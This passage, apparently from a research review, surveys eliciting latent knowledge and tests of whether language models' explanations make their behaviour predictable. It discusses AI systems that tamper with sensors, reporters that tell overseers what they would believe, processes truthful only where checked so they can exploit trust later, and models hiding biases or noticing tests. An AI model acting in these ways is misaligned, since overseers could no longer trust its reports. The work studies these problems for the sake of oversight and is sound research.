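A search also needs good candidates to choose from. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) compares hypotheses that language models write with and without seeing labelled examples. Across five datasets, removing the examples only slightly reduced the accuracy of classifications based on the hypotheses, and in some cases the hypotheses improved. A procedure that repeatedly refined its hypotheses did best, which suggests that the data helped more in selecting hypotheses than in writing them. This is a problem for imitative generalisation if nobody has thought of the useful pattern, because a model that mostly proposes familiar ideas may never produce the right hypothesis for the search to select.

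*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* comes closer to the whole idea. The researchers used a program that raises a language model's reward by rewriting its instructions rather than changing its weights. They ran it on tasks where the reward had flaws that the model could exploit. According to the summary from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, the resulting instructions described the exploits in easily interpreted language. Deleting those descriptions before using the model improved its behaviour and preserved the legitimate gains in performance.

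The experiment shows that a search can store what it learns as text that people can read and edit. But a language model, not a person, used the text, and the researchers could recognise the exploits when they read about them. None of these experiments had people rate the plausibility of candidate texts and then apply the winning text to new questions. Experiments in which a text teaches a weaker recipient to answer new questions resemble the second half of the method.

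### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

An overseer could also question a network that has already learned from the data, to try to get its knowledge out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's machinery. For each plan it considers, it predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and it carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would produce perfect footage by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

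The AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere internally to predict the footage from such a plan. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output to the network, a "reporter", which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on situations where people are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly about plans nobody understands.

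Training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator translates what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms. If the AI tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses the footage and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

The human simulator and the translator both answer that the diamond is gone if a robber carries it off in full view, and that it is safe if the robber is stopped at the door. They disagree only when the footage would fool a person, and those cases cannot be included in the training data because developers would mislabel them. If people make occasional mistakes in the labels, training will favour the human simulator because, unlike the translator, it copies the mistakes.

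The same ambiguity affects any explanation that developers train on cases they can check. Suppose they train a model to explain where its essays come from, and check its explanations against books they have read. The model could learn to report its sources, or to name the sources its readers would believe it used. Testing it on more essays would not help if the readers could check those too. The overseer needs explanations that remain correct in cases the overseer cannot check, but the training data do not show whether the model has learned to give correct explanations in those cases or only convincing ones.

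*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports an experiment on an extreme version of this. The researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how much this closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model could reach with correct labels. On the original tasks, the strong model closed about 20% of the gap, or about 80% with an extra training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. When the researchers wrote the weak model's label into each input, so that the strong model could copy it, the strong model closed 0.2% of the gap, or about 5% with the extra term, though that second figure was very uncertain.

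The labels in this experiment contained many errors, and a model that copied them got the best training score. Developers with accurate labels would be in a better position, since the two reporters would score equally well and training might produce either one. The result still shows that models can readily learn to repeat their supervisor's beliefs when those beliefs are easy to predict. More capable models should predict human beliefs more easily.

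Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a case in which each would fail. One is to have a person operate the vault and label the results, because someone who planned a trick knows about it even if the footage would fool an observer. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, an observer might check three and miss the one that the operator used, so a reporter that simulated only a typical observer would get the answer wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a very thorough person, who checks all 100. That reporter would fail on an attack based on physics that no human knows.

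AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to make accurate predictions may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain them. Christiano and colleagues compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way. By the time people understood one predictor, developers with the same resources could have trained a much stronger one.

Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap, since it searches directly for the changes to people's beliefs that let them predict best. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could find these changes and still not help, because the best way to predict the footage might use concepts so unfamiliar that nothing in it corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They call this problem ontology mismatch. People could then predict every pixel without learning whether the diamond was there. People might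 eventually recognise which parts correspond to familiar objects, but Christiano and colleagues could not describe a general procedure for doing so.

Other remedies would make the human simulator harder to learn. Developers could favour simpler reporters, since a translator need not contain a whole model of human reasoning and so might be a simpler program. But if the AI's own picture of the world is vast and strange, translating it could take a longer program than imitating a person. Developers could instead penalise the reporter for the amount of computing it does. A translator can reuse conclusions that the AI has already reached, so this penalty might favour it even as the AI grows, provided the training questions are hard enough that imitating a person takes a lot of computing. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach promising but leave open whether it would work.

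They also consider rewarding reporters that can answer early in the AI's computation. The AI works out where the diamond is before it works out the footage, so a translator should be able to answer sooner than a simulator. But a robber might hack the camera first and steal the diamond later, if at all. Once the camera is hacked, it is certain that no person will ever see a theft, while the diamond's fate is still undecided. A reporter rewarded for speed could answer "safe" at that moment.

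These counterexamples show that the remedies could fail, but they don't show how often that would happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case that defeats it, because they want a method that will keep working as AI systems improve. They also found it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the AI already understands the situation. An overseer would still need a way to find out whether its reporter was translating.

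### How much the overseer has to know

Christiano had earlier tried to define when an overseer is well enough informed, in *Towards formalizing universality*. The definition compares two sets of estimates, E₁ for the overseer and E₂ for the AI, from the standpoint of an outside observer with expectations E. The overseer's estimates dominate the AI's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

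E[ X | Φ(E₁, E₂) ] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ].

The overseer dominates when the observer trusts the overseer's estimate even after learning the AI's. Suppose the AI has designed a computer, and the overseer puts the chance of a working backdoor at 5% while the AI puts it at 90%. If the overseer dominates, the observer still expects 5% to be about right. jessicat's similar condition for a good score is that nothing the AI knows would let it predict the direction of the overseer's errors.

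An AI may have beliefs that it never states. Christiano therefore counts any beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to a computation from its behaviour. A chess program that plays to win might count as believing that a certain line of play favours black. An overseer *epistemically dominates* a computation if the overseer's stated beliefs dominate all the beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to the computation. A method of building overseers is *universal* if it can produce an overseer that epistemically dominates any given computation, ideally using only slightly more computing power than the computation itself.

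Whether an overseer dominates depends on who is judging. Christiano chose this weaker condition because no overseer could be more accurate on every quantity, since even learning a true fact will push some estimates in the wrong direction. An AI might still fool a dominant overseer by luck, if an assumption that looked silly turned out to be right, but an observer would have no reason to expect that in advance.

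Some kinds of reasoning would be hard to dominate. An AI that simulates a room atom by atom may hold detailed information about the people in it, but to learn it the overseer would have to work out which atoms make up which person. This resembles the problem of finding the diamond in an unfamiliar model of the world. Logical deduction would be easier to dominate. If an AI predicts well by drawing logical conclusions from a few axioms, the overseer can infer from its success that the axioms are probably true, and follow the logic.

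In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu doubted that breaking reasoning into explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led Srinivasa Ramanujan to his mathematical results. HCH is Christiano's idealised overseer, a person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can pass on smaller parts in turn. Mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims step by step, but Zhu knew of nobody since who had reasoned as Ramanujan did.

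Wei Dai, another contributor to these discussions, guessed that the overseer would have to reverse engineer such a mind to find out how and why it works. Training an AI would then amount to programming it by hand through small adjustments, which Dai thought could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to understand only the facts the model has learned, not everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. The fitted formula probably contains no facts that its user doesn't already know, yet fitting it is much easier than working it out by hand.

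On this view, the overseer may trust an intuition just because it has worked. If Ramanujan's hunches about theorems keep turning out to be true, the overseer can accept the next one without knowing where it came from. A track record is not enough when the intuition also contains facts that nobody can check against that record. The worst case is a process that gives true answers to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. The overseer could not learn about the plan from those answers and would have to find out some other way.

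Dai argued that no amount of checking can distinguish a process that is always truthful from one that is truthful only where people can check, because both fit the record equally well. Dai thought the second possibility could keep a probability of almost 50%, which seemed unsafe for a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that a process of the second kind is catastrophic only if it actively works to push the system off course. But even a much lower probability adds up across many processes. If the overseer initially thinks full truthfulness is ten times as likely as the alternative, the alternative still has a 9% chance after any number of successful checks. With ten independent processes, the chance that at least one is truthful only where people can check is about 61%.

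## What a test of generalisation has to show

A test of whether an explanation generalises has to compare people or models who have it with others who lack it, on cases that it did not explain. People's ratings of explanations are easier to collect but are a poor guide. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that ratings did not predict how much an explanation had helped the people who rated it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the model's answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.01 between how plausible people found explanations and how well the explanations let people predict a model. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings cannot account for the near-zero correlation.

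### Measuring prediction

Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in a Muslim country rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. A prediction test measures how often observers forecast such answers correctly, with the explanation and without it. The simulatability gain is

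accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points. The same 9 points would be more impressive if observers had started at 90%, because they would have had few errors left to correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

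In the example, the score is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the observers' errors on balance. A score of zero means it did not help, and a negative score means it misled them more often than it helped.

The normalised score is unstable when the baseline is high. If observers are right 98% of the time without an explanation, one more correct forecast in a hundred gives a normalised gain of 50%. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used repeated runs of two models to estimate that even an observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would reach only 78% for one and 91% for the other.

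Chen and colleagues reported only how accurately people predicted the models' answers with explanations, which they call precision. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. But the models answered the original questions correctly 76% of the time, so a person who knew the right answers might have predicted most of the models' answers without any explanation. To check that the content of the explanations mattered, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that bad explanations mislead people, but not how much good ones help.

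The measured gain also depends on what the observer sees in the baseline. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* normally shows the observer the model's original answer both with and without the explanation. When its researchers removed that answer from the baseline, the smallest model in one family went from the lowest gain in the family to the highest. That model gave the same answer to almost every question, so the observer could predict most of its answers after seeing one, and this was counted as a gain from the explanation.

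The size of the gain also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations to two language models acting as observers, one weaker and one stronger. The weaker observer gained about 31 points on average, and the stronger one, which could already predict more without help, gained about 15.

### Testing students after the explanations are gone

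In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) test what a student, either a person or a model, learns from explanations. Students study examples with a teacher's answers, and some also get an explanation of each answer. All of them then answer new examples without explanations. The researchers measure the value of the explanations by how much more often the students who received them match the teacher's answers.

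Pruthi and colleagues compare this to studying past applications to a graduate school to predict the admissions committee's next decisions. The committee's reasons should help, but a letter saying only that there were too many applicants would not. The committee could also cheat the test by handing over its entire decision procedure, which for a neural network means all its weights. The researchers prevent this by allowing only explanations that people can read and by using student models built differently from the teacher model.

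This framework scores students on matching the teacher, f(x), not on getting the correct answer, c(x). An experimenter has to score the same test against correct answers to find out whether an overseer has learned the subject. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few studies have done this.

In one experiment the teachers were human experts, who had marked the passages that made a film review positive or negative. After training on 600 reviews, a language-model student matched 75.5% of the experts' labels without the marked passages and 81.5% with them. After 1,200 reviews, the advantage fell from 6 percentage points to 2.9. When the teacher was a question-answering model, explanations added 7.9 points after 250 examples and nothing after 16,000. Explanations seem to help most when examples are scarce, as they would be for an overseer who can study only a few of an AI's decisions.

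Pruthi and colleagues also compared seven automatic methods of highlighting the words behind a model's verdict on a review. As a control, they added a trivial method that highlights the opening words of a positive review and the next few words of a negative one. These highlights reveal the verdict perfectly but nothing else about it. They report that this control did no better than giving no explanation, which was true for most students. But one simple student scored 71.1% with no explanations, 77.4% with the trivial ones and 75.8% with random highlights. The method that performed best overall raised this student's score only to 78.1%. Perhaps the extra task of predicting highlights helped it learn, whatever the highlights were. A teaching test therefore needs one group that gets meaningless explanations and another that gets none.

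They then tried the test on 30 people, who saw 40 reviews with highlights and predicted the model's verdicts on 20 reviews without highlights. The model judged 93.5% of reviews correctly, so people could have predicted its verdicts well just by judging the reviews themselves. To prevent this, the researchers chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. People who had seen highlights from two real methods scored 68% and 69%, and people who had seen random highlights scored 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a test with so few participants could easily miss a real benefit.

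### Testing coverage on bad actions that nobody has disclosed

A matching test for coverage would start with a class of bad actions that has many known members, such as twenty-one ways of disguising a copied book. The AI shows the overseer a copy disguised in one of these ways and explains the disguise. The overseer then judges a mixture of honest manuscripts and copies disguised in the other twenty ways. A second overseer judges the same mixture after seeing the same copy, labelled as a copy but without the explanation.

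The result is the difference between how many undisclosed disguises each overseer recognises when both raise false alarms at the same rate. If the rates could differ, an overseer who had become suspicious of everything would appear to have learned a lot. Someone other than the AI has to choose which disguises to hold back, or the AI could explain whatever feature the test uses.

Such a test would estimate k, the number of disguises one explanation covers in the example of Saunders's scheme. If the explanation lets the overseer recognise five of twenty disguises drawn at random from 1,000, k is probably about 250. A harder version would let the AI choose its next disguise after learning which ones the overseer can recognise, since an AI with a reason to cheat would avoid those. None of the studies that developed the prediction and teaching measures included a test like this, and it is unclear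 whether anyone has run one.

### Explanations that contain the answer

If an explanation ends with "so the applicant should be rejected", an observer can predict the decision without following the reasoning. Hase and colleagues estimate that the explanations people wrote for two standard datasets revealed the answer about 85% and 97% of the time. They do not consider this a fault, because a good explanation usually points to its conclusion. But a test should measure whether the rest of the explanation helps the observer predict the decision.

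Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, classes an explanation as leaking if an observer who sees only the explanation, without the question, can name the model's answer. It then takes the simulatability gain separately for the two groups and averages them with equal weight:

½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on the others).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 26 points, and the adjusted gain is 10. The adjustment can even reverse a result. For one system that Hase and colleagues tested, an observer given the explanations predicted 93.7% of the answers, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead.

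Pruthi and colleagues object that this measure is undefined if every explanation leaks the answer. They also object that if all but one leak it, the measure can give a high score to explanations that do nothing but leak. Half the score then depends on the one explanation that doesn't. Testing on a different case from the one explained removes most of the problem, provided the baseline observer also knows the answer in the explained case.

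### How far the new cases should be from the old

If a new case barely differs from the explained one, the model will usually give the same answer. An observer can then predict the new answer well by repeating the earlier one, so the explanation adds little. A test that changes only one feature at a time also misses decisions that depend on several features together.

A new case that is too different from the original tests whether the observer has information that the explanation left out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who understands that the model compares weights may still fail to predict its answer, because the explanation does not include the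 model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. This is a flaw in the test for a researcher measuring faithfulness, but for an overseer it would be a real knowledge gap, since knowing how the AI reasons is not enough without the facts it reasons from.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its new cases from real records, such as descriptions of patients, that differ from the original in at most two features. When the limit rose to three and then five features for one model, the normalised gain fell. A gain therefore means little unless researchers also report how much the new cases differ from the original.

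How researchers choose the new cases can also favour the explanation. Chen and colleagues had language models write questions that an explanation seemed likely to settle, then dropped those for which it implied no answer, which was about 40% of the general-knowledge questions. An overseer cannot drop the decisions that an explanation fails to settle. An explanation that settles very little can still have high precision on the remaining questions, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between those questions. For example, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" bears on a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". Generality and precision were unrelated, so researchers need to report both.

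Hong and Roth compared several ways of changing a question, such as replacing a key term with a related one or changing "all" to "some". No method produced the largest gain from explanations for every model and observer. They consider changes that produce larger gains a more informative test, which is reasonable for comparing kinds of explanation. But researchers who choose cases after seeing where explanations help will overestimate how much explanations help in general, so they should choose the cases before anyone sees the results.

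### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation may help observers predict a model's answers because it is a sensible text about the question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, observers who had no explanation often wrongly expected the answer to change when the question did. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer, and explanations cut the rate by roughly a third to a half. Almost any good argument for the original answer might have had some of this effect.

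To check whether any sensible text would work as well as a model's own explanation, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave the employee's short time at the company as the main reason, and Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

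The replacement explanation must come from a model that gave the same original answer, because otherwise it could fail just because it supports a different answer. The researchers also excluded explanations from models in the same family, which might reason alike. If the model's own explanations still do better, they probably contain information about that model that another model could not infer from its answer, which is evidence of privileged access. The difference may understate how faithful the explanations are, because two models can reach the same answer for the same reasons.

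The control also doesn't test whether an explanation is useful. If observers go from 70% to 79% with either text, the overseer gains 9 points whoever wrote it. But the overseer has no evidence that the AI revealed anything only it knew, and informed oversight depends on such facts.

### Rare failures and explainers with nothing to hide

An average gain counts every case equally. Suppose explanations correct 14 of an overseer's 100 forecasts and spoil 5 that would have been right. This is the same 9-point gain as before, but if those five are the cases where the AI does serious harm, the overseer would have been better off without the explanations. The average can also be positive when explanations mislead on a whole subject. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, one model had a normalised gain of 34% overall but −30% on moral dilemmas.

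A random test can miss very rare failures. If explanations conceal a disastrous action in one of every 10,000 cases, a random test of 7,000 cases has about a 50% chance of including no such case. Researchers would have to search for these failures deliberately, and even if they found none, some could still exist.

Most of these tests also use explainers that have no reason to mislead. A model that predicts heart disease from a patient's record loses nothing by naming the features it used, whereas Saunders's plagiarist may lose its reward. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open how explanations in harmless settings relate to those of a model trying to obscure its reasoning. Researchers can get closer to that situation by rewarding the explainer when the overseer misses something, or by training the model to hide a planted behaviour. Even then, the model may notice that it is being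 tested, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports occasional signs of this.

### Known answers as a stand-in for unknown ones

All these tests need known answers, but informed oversight matters most where the overseer has none. In a prediction test, the experimenter gets the answer by running the model on the changed input. An overseer who can do that does not need an explanation to predict the model's output.

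Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, accept this about their own test, in which the question is whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They argue that the problem is largely unavoidable. Tools that read a model's internal activity are most valuable when nothing else can check their findings, for example when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even though it never wrote that down. Anthropic has used such tools on questions like this in the reports that accompany its models, usually with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

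Karvonen and colleagues therefore propose a proxy test, which has known answers but uses the same form of question as the real cases. In both, the investigator has to explain why an unusual behaviour happened. Good results on the proxy would be some reason to trust a method where nobody can check its answers. They found that three tools did badly on it, which is a bad sign for harder cases.

Their main caveat is that the proxy's value depends on how far the causes that prompt edits can reveal overlap with the causes investigators care about. An edit can remove a misleading phrase from a prompt, but there may be no edit that cleanly removes a suspicion or a goal the model acquired in training. They are somewhat encouraged that many of their edits depend on how the model represents its input, such as which way it reads an ambiguous sentence. But they filtered out behaviours with no coherent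 cause and edits that changed several things at once, so their cases are tidier than those an investigator would meet.

No one knows the best possible score on Karvonen and colleagues' test, because some effects of an edit may be unpredictable until someone makes it. They therefore measure how much each tool improves on a predictor that sees only the conversation. This lets them compare tools, but a tool could fail to improve on that baseline because the conversation already contained most of the usable information. The same tool might still be useful when the conversation doesn't help with the prediction.

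A good score is harder to interpret if developers trained the explainer on human judgements, because the direct translator and the human simulator from the SmartVault example would both pass any test on cases that their trainers could check. Experimenters can partly address this problem by withholding certain facts from the people who train the explainer and from the person acting as overseer, then marking the explanations themselves. An explainer that had learned to repeat its trainers' beliefs would fail, though one that had learned to imitate a better-informed expert would still pass.

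## Experiments on predicting a model from its own explanations

Most tests of whether language models' explanations make the models predictable build on an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and picked which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. The models either reasoned step by step before each answer or justified it afterwards. Observers read these explanations and predicted the model's answers to related questions.

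Chen and colleagues expected the reasoning to be a better guide than the justifications, because the model writes it before choosing an answer, but they found no clear difference. For GPT-4's answers to the general-knowledge questions, observers predicted 81.1% correctly from the reasoning and 83.9% from the justifications. For its choices between replies, the figures were 93.0% and 91.5%.

The models picked the reply people preferred only 67% of the time, but the observer predicted 89% of their picks. An observer who knew only which replies people preferred would probably have done much worse. However, the observer on this task was GPT-4, so it was predicting itself and a close relative, and it may tend to pick the same replies.

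### Eighteen models and a baseline

Unlike Chen and colleagues' study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a baseline without explanations, and it covers far more models. It tested 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In six of the seven datasets, each model read short descriptions and judged whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, or whether a bank's marketing would succeed. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset. Five observer models, including some of the 18, predicted a model's answer to one case in a pair after seeing its answer to the other.

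Explanations helped the observers predict all 18 models. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. The explanations therefore carried some information about the models' criteria, at least on average and where no model had an obvious reason to mislead. The result was similar when the observers read a model's chain of thought instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

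The gain rose steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial models, where making models reason harder added little. So there is little reason to expect explanations to improve just because developers build larger models.

The normalised gain, averaged over all the models, varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers does not account for most of the remaining errors. It capped the gain at 78% and 91% for two of the models, but their explanations achieved only about 35%.

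The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to predict wrongly. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the commercial models they list. Consulting several observers would not protect an overseer in these cases, because the observers all make the same mistake.

In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved and hit the men. An observer who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again. A preference for sparing the women would account for both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

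The researchers found little sign that models commonly conceal biases, though this looks like a case of it. In the income task, explanations were 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people had different levels of education. A difference in sex, race or age did not raise the risk. In the breast cancer task, the risk was about 1.8 times as high when only one of the patients had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter to a task.

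### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

All the observers in that study were models, but Hong and Roth also tested people. They gave 28 student volunteers general-knowledge questions that GPT-4 had answered, and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. There were 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Participants predicted first from GPT-4's original answer alone, then with its explanation as well. Hong and Roth told them to predict what GPT-4 would answer even if they thought it was wrong.

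Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, so it could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is a problem for oversight, because an overseer who feels sure of a prediction is less likely to check it.

The participants also wrote down their reasons. They did well when a follow-up question depended on a criterion that GPT-4 had stated. Some explanations contained a detail that sounded relevant and led them to abandon a correct first guess. For example, one participant based a wrong prediction about police officers on a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs.

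The models that Hong and Roth used as observers seemed to gain far more than people did, about 31 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. Much of this gain came from the scoring, which counted declining to guess as an error. The models could decline, but people always had to answer. In one comparison, the weaker model's overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

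Models may also be poor substitutes for people in this kind of test. Where Hong and Roth could compare the two, a model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when coin tosses would have matched about half. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implied about a new question. It is therefore unclear whether human overseers would gain as much as the five observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

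### A model's reasoning compared with highlighted evidence

An overseer could also get explanations without asking the model, by testing which parts of the input affect its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two approaches on questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passages did not answer. Three small open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the observer, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without an explanation.

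Hong and Roth explained each answer from outside the model by altering parts of the passage and measuring how much the answer changed. They then used a fixed template to tell the observer that the model mainly relied on the most influential sentence or word. In another version, a language model reworded this evidence more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers the observer predicted exactly.

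| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The models' reasoning helped the observer most, but a single sentence from the passage helped more than the justifications the models wrote after answering. When Hong and Roth showed the observer the three most influential sentences, the average gain rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Rewording the evidence made it more fluent but removed most of the benefit.

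The gap between reasoning and justifications is surprising because neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their January study, had found a clear difference. It may be because both questions in this experiment were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could contain facts that answered the other. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer had expected the model to give a founding date for the eastern office, but after reading the reasoning, it correctly predicted that the model would find no answer.

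Swapping reasoning between models supports this interpretation. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama, and 18.2 on average when the observer was predicting the other two models. So about three quarters of the benefit came from information that was useful for predicting any of the models. Part of the remaining quarter may come from cases where the models had answered the original question differently. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* excluded such cases from its own swaps.

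Hong and Roth also trained smaller student models to imitate a model's answers, either from the answers alone or from the answers and explanations. Reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the students' predictions on new questions. The influential sentences, which had helped an observer who could read them, did not reliably help students trained on them.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

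*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similar split between general and model-specific information. Replacing a model's own explanation with another model's reduced the normalised gain by 1.7 points for the Gemma 3 models and 4.3 for the GPT-5 models, with the other families in between. The difference was statistically clear in every family but small, as another model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

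The models' own explanations therefore contained something that the outsiders' did not. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage even though they do not reason before answering, so it can't come entirely from access to reasoning text. Models that do reason first might also be reporting from that text, which an outsider has not seen.

Earlier work points in the same direction. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could.

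People can still disagree about what the advantage means, because the outsider in the swap experiment was explaining its own answer and had never studied the model that the observer was trying to predict. An outsider that had seen thousands of that model's decisions would be much harder to beat, and is closer to what an overseer could arrange.

A model might also have this advantage without being able to inspect itself. If training made it weight salary heavily when predicting who will leave a company, the same training might make it mention salary when explaining such a prediction. This would help an observer, but would not mean the model could report an influence it had never learned to talk about. Karvonen and colleagues, who also study models' accounts of their own behaviour, avoid assuming that models produce these accounts through introspection or privileged access.

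### Training models to explain themselves better

Chen and colleagues warned that training models on people's approval might not make their explanations more predictive, and suggested training on observers' predictions instead, which Hase and Potts have now done. They add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the model gives its reasoning and an answer. An observer model reads the reasoning and predicts how the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewritten reasoning and less likely to produce the original.

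This worked well for planted cues. On one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After training, the observer caught 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, and false alarms stayed below 3%. The training also helped with cues the model had not seen before. Telling models how the test worked, or asking them to reason more thoroughly, helped much less.

Hase and Potts give the example of a user who ate her husband's last doughnut and asks whether it was a big deal, with an added cue that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that the act was minor and agreed with her. After training, it gave the same answer, but reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to fit her opinion. The training made the model's deference visible in its reasoning without reducing it.

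The improvement was much smaller on ordinary follow-up questions with no planted cue, where observers' accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's new answers becoming easier to predict from its original one, rather than from the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on a broad set of exam questions. Hase and Potts trained separately on cues and on ordinary questions, and saw no transfer between the two.

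The method also did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts use a score that combines detecting a cue's influence with avoiding false alarms. Training raised one model's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model seems to have learned to report a familiar kind of influence, which is less useful to an overseer than learning to report whatever influences it.

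Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say how their answer would change if a certain part of the prompt were removed. Belinda Li and colleagues had used a similar question in 2025 to test for privileged access. Guo and colleagues' main model had 8 billion parameters. In one task, the removable part was a hint about the answer to an exam question. In another, it was an instruction that presented a moral story in the first or third person. In a third, it was a description of the user's role that might affect whether the model refused a request.

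The researchers worked out the correct answers to these questions from the model's behaviour before training. But training also changes how a model behaves, so by the end some of those answers were out of date. A model that had only memorised them would keep describing its old behaviour.

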